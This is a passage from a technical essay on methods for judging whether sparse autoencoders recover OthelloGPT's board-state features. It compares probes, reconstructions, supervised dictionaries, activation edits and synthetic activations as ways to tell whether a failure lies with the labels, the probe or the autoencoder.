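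The scores suggest that the best latents may detect only whether a corner is occupied. In layer 2, the two highest scores are 0.950 and 0.948, both for corners, where "stable" just means "occupied". The second of these latents also scores well for the squares along one edge from its corner, with 0.907 for the square next to the corner, then 0.891, 0.877, 0.864 and 0.851. A latent that detected only whether the corner was occupied would also score well nearby and less well further away, because by the paper's definition an edge disc can be stable only if an unbroken row of discs connects it to a corner, and the further the disc is from one corner, the more likely it is that the row starts from the other.

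The paper acknowledges that its "stability" latents might reflect a mixture of edge and corner configurations, partly because the results varied between its two random seeds. One could check this using only positions where the corner is occupied. If a latent still predicted which edge discs were stable, it would have to detect more than the corner.

These results don't support the paper's claim that SAEs give more disentangled features than probes. The paper has no probe trained for stability to compare the latents with. Also, a latent that scores above 0.85 for seven squares is hardly a disentangled feature for any one of them, though it might be a very clean feature for an occupied corner.

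### How easily a rule can fit

Two descriptions can fit a latent equally well. Zhang describes one SAE latent in layer 0 as tracking the move list, because it is active until someone plays a certain square. For any square outside the centre, "this square is empty" is true in the same positions, so a researcher who started from board properties would count the latent as a match for that property. A transcoder latent in layer 2 has the rule "all four corners are occupied and three edges are full", but it was active only after the last move of the game, so "the board is full" would probably describe it as well.

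Zhang's F1 scores may also be higher than they would be in real games. He sampled equal numbers of positions where a latent was active and inactive. On a balanced sample, a rule that is right in 99% of both kinds of position gets an F1 of 0.99. But the average latent in the layer 4 SAE is active in only about 3% of positions, and at that rate the same rule would have a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.86. Zhang doesn't say whether the validation positions were balanced too, but if they were, some of the near-perfect rules make many false predictions in real games.

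Rare latents can also match a rule by chance, because Zhang included any latent with at least three active and three inactive examples. With only six examples, an unrelated statement that is true half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the active from the inactive ones, so about 22 of 700 such statements would do so by luck. Testing rules on new positions removes most of these chance matches, but not when a latent has only a handful of examples.

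A rule that holds on new positions may still describe the input and not anything the network has learned. This risk is greatest in layer 0, where many rules are about which squares have been played, because the move list already contains that information. When Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network with random weights, some latents still partly matched the board. Neither Zhang nor *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports fitting trees to an untrained network.

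Starting from latents has a clear advantage when the list of statements includes competing ways of labelling the discs, because nobody has to decide beforehand which is right. Zhang's trees could use either black and white or mine and theirs. For one transcoder latent in layer 4, a single test, "this square holds an opponent's disc", was enough to reach an F1 of 0.96. Zhang doesn't report how often the trees used each set of labels, which would be a useful test of the player-relative labels that doesn't rely on a probe. The trees are still limited to the statements that someone thought to include.

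## Tests that show whether the autoencoder, the probe or the labels failed

When no latent matches "C4 is mine", there are at least five possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, the probe may read something the network doesn't use, several latents may share the property, the SAE may have lost it, or the score may have missed a good latent. Six tests can help tell these apart. Researchers have run some of them on OthelloGPT, but three that bear directly on a missing match seem to have no published results: reading the board from the SAE's reconstruction, reading it from a limited number of latents, and training an SAE on artificial activations with known components.

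### Relabel the squares and probe again

Researchers should check the labels first, because wrong labels can make a sound SAE fail almost any later test. They can do this by keeping the activations fixed, training a set of probes for each candidate labelling, and comparing their accuracy with that of probes on a random network and on the move list alone. If the probes do well with one labelling and badly with another, as they did with mine/theirs and black/white respectively, researchers should score the SAE again with the better labelling. If the probes do badly with every labelling, the network may lack the variable or may store it nonlinearly.

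Correct labels can fail this test even when the probe is sound. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks with OthelloGPT's architecture on two rule sets at once, using 20 million games from each. Some move lists are legal under both rule sets but lead to different boards. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it flanks. If Black flanks three white discs in a row, standard Othello turns all three black, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle one white. A program can label that square correctly for either game.

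In another variant, DelFlank, players place discs next to their own, and flanked discs disappear from the board. Chawla and colleagues trained probes that read the DelFlank board accurately in ordinary DelFlank games. On move lists that are also legal in standard Othello, the accuracy of these probes after the fifth layer fell to about 67%, while probes for the standard board were about 99% accurate. The network represented these games as standard Othello, which was reasonable because only about 19 out of 20 million random DelFlank games should still be legal under both rule sets at move 10. An SAE trained on these activations would not be expected to represent the DelFlank board, so a low score against DelFlank labels would not show that the SAE had failed.

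The same experiment checks whether a probe reads information the network has computed or computes it itself. Chawla and colleagues pushed activations at layer 2 along a direction that distinguishes the two games, and the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. The moves were unchanged, so the improvement probably came from what the network computed between those layers.

Relabelling should also include properties that a player wouldn't think of. In the network trained on standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the fourth layer's MLP writes strongly to the representation of a square when the two rule sets give that square different states, and hardly at all when they give it the same state. A latent for "C4's state differs between the two games" would describe this network well, but it would match no board property on either game's list.

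### Run a fixed probe on the reconstruction and the error

Every activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, and a linear probe's score divides in the same way. If $w$ is the weight vector for "C4 is mine" minus the one for "C4 is theirs", then

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot \hat{x} + w\cdot e .$$

Suppose the score is 3, so the probe labels the disc "mine". If the reconstruction contributes 2.4 and the error 0.6, the SAE has kept the information. If the reconstruction contributes −0.2 and the error 3.2, the probe would label the disc "theirs" from the reconstruction alone.

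The test takes a probe trained on ordinary activations and applies it, without retraining, to the SAE's reconstruction and error on new games. The average reconstruction should be added to the error first, because the probe's scores depend partly on the constant part of an activation. High accuracy on the reconstruction means that the SAE preserved the property, regardless of how its latents divide it up. If accuracy on the reconstruction drops to chance while the probe remains accurate on the error, the SAE has probably lost the property. Training a new probe on the reconstruction would check this, since the SAE might have moved the information to a different direction.

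A property counts as lost only if it is readable from the error and not from the reconstruction. Testing the error alone isn't enough, because the usual sparsity penalty shrinks reconstructions. If $\hat{x} = 0.8x$, the error is $0.2x$, and a new probe could read the whole board from either. Shrinkage of this size is realistic in Othello. Karvonen and colleagues report a score of about 0.80 for their Othello SAEs and 0.98 for their chess SAEs, where 1 means no shrinkage.

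No one seems to have published a result for this test on OthelloGPT. Karvonen and colleagues' loss recovered metric is related, but it measures how well the network predicts moves from the reconstruction, not whether the reconstruction preserves the state of a particular square. The test would take little compute, because their networks and SAEs are public and their own evaluation of an SAE takes less than five minutes on one processor.

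### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

A probe gives directions for reading the board state from activations, but an SAE also has to reconstruct the activations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) proposes a supervised dictionary as a standard that does both. A supervised dictionary is a set of vectors, computed with labels, that are added together to reconstruct activations, as in an SAE's decoder. In the simplest version, the vector for each value of a variable is the average activation when the variable has that value, minus the overall average.

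The test used GPT-2 Small, a language model, and sentences that name two people, repeat one name, and end where the other name should follow. Three variables describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names first appear. Adding three vectors, one for each variable, to the average activation reconstructed the original activation well. In more than 80% of cases, the model made the same prediction when one vector was swapped to change a variable as when the activation was replaced with a real one from the changed sentence.

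For Othello, the reconstruction would be

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{s=1}^{64} d_{s,\,y(s)} ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$, and $d_{s,y(s)}$ is the vector for that label on that square. Because the labels of neighbouring squares are correlated, it would be better to fit all the vectors together by least squares, as Makelov and colleagues recommend in such cases.

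The share of variance that this dictionary explains would help in interpreting the share that an SAE explains. Huben's first SAE explained 83% of the variance, leaving 17% unexplained. That 17% could include up to a third of the board's contribution if the board accounted for 50% of the variance, or all of it if the board accounted for 10%.

A supervised dictionary also lets us compare labels without a probe. Makelov and colleagues show that if a linear method can't detect a variable, the simple averages for its values approach zero as the data grow. A dictionary for "black" and "white" discs should therefore explain much less of the variance than one for "mine" and "theirs".

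Karvonen and colleagues object that supervised dictionaries require a good understanding of the model's computations and so won't scale to large models. This objection matters less in Othello, where labels take almost no effort to produce, but it still applies. Makelov and colleagues found the choice of variables crucial, and they accept that quite different choices might fit a model equally well.

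### Train a probe on a few latents

If several latents share a property, a linear probe limited to a few of them should recover it. To test this, one picks a few latents for each property using one set of games, trains the probe on their activations, and measures its accuracy on other games. One then repeats this with more latents to see how accuracy changes. Bloom suggested this test for OthelloGPT in 2024, but no results seem to have appeared. Board reconstruction is a rough substitute, but it doesn't limit the number of latents.

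The number of latents at which accuracy stops rising would also hint at how the SAE groups squares. If it represents squares in pairs, "C4 is mine" is split across three latents, one for each state of the other square. If it represents them in groups of four, "C4 is mine" is split across 27. A simple rule is to answer "mine" when any of the chosen latents is active. The table shows how often this rule would correctly tell "mine" from "theirs" on occupied squares, if the two are equally common and the latents share the "mine" cases evenly.

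| Latents in the probe | Three latents share "mine" | 27 latents share "mine" | No latent distinguishes colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 52% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With one latent, the second and third cases look almost the same, although the SAE has all the information in the second and none in the third. The test needs a limit on the number of latents, because a probe given hundreds might compute the board from latents for individual moves. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from that computation.

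Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran the test on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The single SAE latent that correlated best with each concept did clearly worse than a probe. But classifiers given all the latents recovered the concepts almost perfectly, and most latents were sensitive to only one concept. When probes were limited to a set number of latents, their accuracy generally rose until they had ten.

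This is much like the contrast between coverage and board reconstruction in Othello. Ten shouldn't be taken as a forecast for Othello, though, because latents might divide a concept such as "science" by subtopic, while they could divide the state of C4 only according to something else on the board or in the game.

### Edit with the latents and with the probe direction

Editing activations can show whether latents control a property as well as detect it. For the same position and target board, one edit adds the probe direction for the new state of C4, and the other turns off the latents for the old state and turns on those for the new one. The latent edit should keep the SAE's original reconstruction error in the activation, as Mueller and colleagues do, so that the network receives no other change. Each edit's score is how closely the predicted moves match the legal moves on the target board.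 Random vectors and unrelated latents, scaled to make a change of the same length, serve as controls.

If both edits work, the latents carry the property in a form the network uses. If only the probe edit works, the latents either miss part of the property or detect it without controlling it. If only the latent edit works, the probe direction is a poor standard for judging the SAE. If neither works, the network may not use the property at that layer. However, probe edits can also fail on a property the network does use, as they did in one of Brodjian and colleagues' games.

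A successful edit doesn't show that its direction is the only right one. In the network trained on both standard Othello and DelFlank, Chawla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 between the two games' probe directions, yet the standard Othello probe edited DelFlank boards nearly as well as the DelFlank probe did. A latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with a probe direction might therefore control the square just as well. But these edits changed all eight layers at once, and Chawla and colleagues say they might have been stronger than necessary, so weaker edits might reveal a difference.

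Showing that two sets of directions match "up to a rotation" doesn't help much either. Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on standard Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move tokens. The probes for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Shuffled probes also reached 0.68 after their best rotation, because a rotation of a 512-dimensional space has many degrees of freedom for aligning 192 vectors.

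One weakness of editing with latents is that somebody has to decide which ones stand for C4. Makelov and colleagues avoid this by taking a real activation for the original input, $a_s$, and one for the changed input, $a_t$. They then look for at most $k$ latents to remove from the first or copy from the second that bring the first as close as possible to the second:

$$\min_{|R\,\cup A|\le k}\ \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\rVert_2 .$$

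Here $u_i$ is a decoder direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the latent's values in the two activations. $R$ contains latents that are active in the first activation, and $A$ contains latents that are active in the second. $R$ and $A$ can be chosen separately for each input, so the test doesn't penalise an SAE for dividing a variable in an unexpected way. Using this test on Othello would require pairs of games that reach boards differing in a single disc, and a program could search for such pairs.

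On GPT-2 Small, SAEs trained only on the task's sentences could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the name the model should predict, with two to six latents. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more. These general-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random starting values, which is a low standard. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might improve these results.

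Edits should also leave other squares unchanged. Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each concept to five times its highest normal value and measured the effect on every concept they had labelled. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. For standard SAEs on Pythia-70M, this ratio averaged 0.29 when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. The sum covers seven to nine other concepts, so the intended effect was still at least twice the average side effect. Setting the latents so high could also have caused some of the side effects.

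Changing the latents had side effects even though they scored well as detectors. The side effects didn't come from interactions between latents, since changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. In Othello, it would be easy to check for side effects by running the probes for the other 63 squares after each edit.

Davis and colleagues compared probe edits with autoencoder edits on a chess network, and the probe edits worked much better. There doesn't seem to be a similar comparison on OthelloGPT that uses the same positions and target boards for both.

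### Vary the autoencoder and keep the labels

A good test keeps the labels and activations fixed and changes one property of the SAE at a time (random seed, number of latents, sparsity or architecture), with L0 as steady as possible when the property isn't sparsity. If the match between the SAE's features and the board changes, the SAE or its interaction with the score must be responsible. If the match stays low throughout, the labels or the network's own units become more likely explanations.

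Researchers have run this test on OthelloGPT more than any other. Karvonen and colleagues trained about 500 Othello SAEs, using four training methods and a hundredfold range of starting sparsity penalties, but only two widths. Cao and colleagues compared eight architectures and found that the choice of SAE greatly affected board reconstruction and also affected how well the latents revealed illegal moves.

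Latents that recur across several seeds aren't necessarily the network's own units. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs repeatedly split a two-valued variable, the order of the names, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. These latents were more similar across seeds and training data than chance would produce. Makelov and colleagues then made artificial data from two overlapping clouds of points, where an ideal SAE would use one latent for each cloud. An SAE with enough randomly initialised latents could get a lower loss than the ideal one, at any sparsity penalty and with any amount of data. The loss itself can therefore cause an unwanted split, which can recur in every run.

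Makelov and colleagues also found that a stronger variable can reduce the number of latents SAEs learn for a weaker one. In one part of GPT-2 Small, both names were present and mattered about equally to the output. The vectors for the predicted name were slightly longer, and the SAEs learned many latents for it but few for the repeated name. The more of the predicted name's vectors they subtracted from the activations, the more latents the SAEs learned for the repeated name.

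Something similar could explain why Huben's first nine matches were all for empty squares. One could test this by subtracting a growing share of each square's "empty" vector from the activations before training the SAE, then counting the latents for "mine" and "theirs". If the count rose, the original SAE would have missed colour because emptiness was stronger in the activations, not because the network doesn't represent colour on single squares.

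### Train on activations with a known answer

None of the tests so far can show what an SAE would learn if the network did store each square separately. To test this, one can create artificial activations by assigning a vector to each of the 192 combinations of square and label. The activation for a real Othello board is then the sum of the 64 vectors that apply, perhaps with some noise. One trains the same kind of SAE on these activations and scores it in the same way. If this SAE has no latent for C4, a missing C4 latent on OthelloGPT is no evidence about how OthelloGPT stores the board. If it has latents for all the single squares but the SAE trained on OthelloGPT has few, the network's activations must differ from the artificial ones in a way that affects what the SAE learns.

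Even when the vectors are known, more than one set of latents can be correct. An autoencoder with latents only for discs, and the empty board in its constant vector, would reconstruct these activations just as well as one with latents for all 192 combinations of square and state, so both have to be scored as correct.

Random vectors would be simplest, while vectors from a supervised dictionary would have realistic lengths and angles. The vectors could also come from the probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. The paper edits activations by converting changes in the probe's matrix for the board back into changes in the activation, and the same conversion could produce artificial activations for whole boards.

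A second artificial dataset should contain vectors for pairs or runs of discs instead of single squares. Training an SAE on it would show what scores to expect if the network uses combinations, and we could then check which dataset gives results closer to those from OthelloGPT.

No result of this kind seems to be available for Othello boards. The paper on tensor product probes built activations from random vectors, but trained a probe on them rather than an SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on data with known features, but those features didn't describe Othello boards.

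### From results to a verdict

| Pattern of results | Verdict | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probes do badly with these labels and well with others, and the SAE's score also improves with the others | The labels are wrong | Whether a third set would fit better still |
| The probe is accurate, but edits with the probe, the supervised dictionary and the latents all fail to change the predicted moves as expected | The probe reads something that the network doesn't use at this layer | Whether an earlier layer uses it |
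| The property is readable from the reconstruction, no single latent matches it, and a small group of latents recovers it | Several latents share the property | Whether the SAE or the network combines squares, which artificial activations could help to settle |
| The property is readable from the activation and the error, but not from the reconstruction or any small group of latents | The SAE lost the property | Whether another SAE would keep it |
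| The property is readable from one latent's values, and edits with that latent work, but the score is low | The score is misleading | Which threshold or measure would detect the latent |

Real results may fit more than one row. An SAE could lose some squares, split others among several latents, and get a misleading score for both.

### Three cases

An SAE can score low because it is tested against labels for black and white discs. When the data include both players' turns, linear probes do far worse with these labels than with mine and theirs. The labels are wrong, so the low score isn't evidence about the SAE. Skipping the first test could make the later ones misleading, because a black-and-white probe already fails on the original activation, and its failure on the reconstruction couldn't show that the SAE lost anything.

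A probe on a few latents could be wrong in either direction. If the SAE has one latent for "C4 is mine", one for "C4 is theirs" and one for whose turn it is, a linear probe on all three can't identify black discs reliably. If the SAE instead has one latent for "C4 is mine and Black is to move" and another for "C4 is theirs and White is to move", adding their values identifies black discs perfectly, because the ReLU in the SAE's encoder has done the multiplication that a linear probe can't. The probe's success then wouldn't be evidence that the network stores black and white.

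Huben's SAE found only 9 of 180 board-state properties. The player-relative labels pass the first test, and his probes could read all 180 properties. Other methods of training SAEs raised the count, so the training explains part of the shortfall. His strict AUROC threshold probably explains some of it too.

For most of the missing properties, then, either the SAE lost them or several latents share them. Huben's results can't distinguish these possibilities, but running his original probes on the SAE's reconstructions, without retraining them, could. Those probes got 90% of squares right on the original activations. If they still got close to 90% on the reconstructions, the SAE kept nearly all the board information they could decode, and the title's "find only 9/180" would describe how the SAE divides the board rather than how much of it the SAE captures. If accuracy on colour fell to chance,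 and a newly trained probe did no better, Huben's original interpretation would be largely right.

In the case with coverage of 0.52 and board reconstruction of 0.95, the labels again pass, and the high reconstruction score means that the SAE can't have lost much board information. Many of the properties are each spread across several latents, so coverage is a misleading measure of how much board information the SAE contains.

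The remaining gap between 0.95 and the linear probe's 0.99 could come from lost information or from the rule's requirement that each latent be at least 95% precise. If a fixed probe scored 0.99 on the reconstructions, the rule would explain the gap. Artificial activations would help answer the larger question of why latents share properties. If an SAE trained on sums of single-square vectors also got a coverage of about 0.52 from the same code, the OthelloGPT score would not be evidence that the network itself combines squares.
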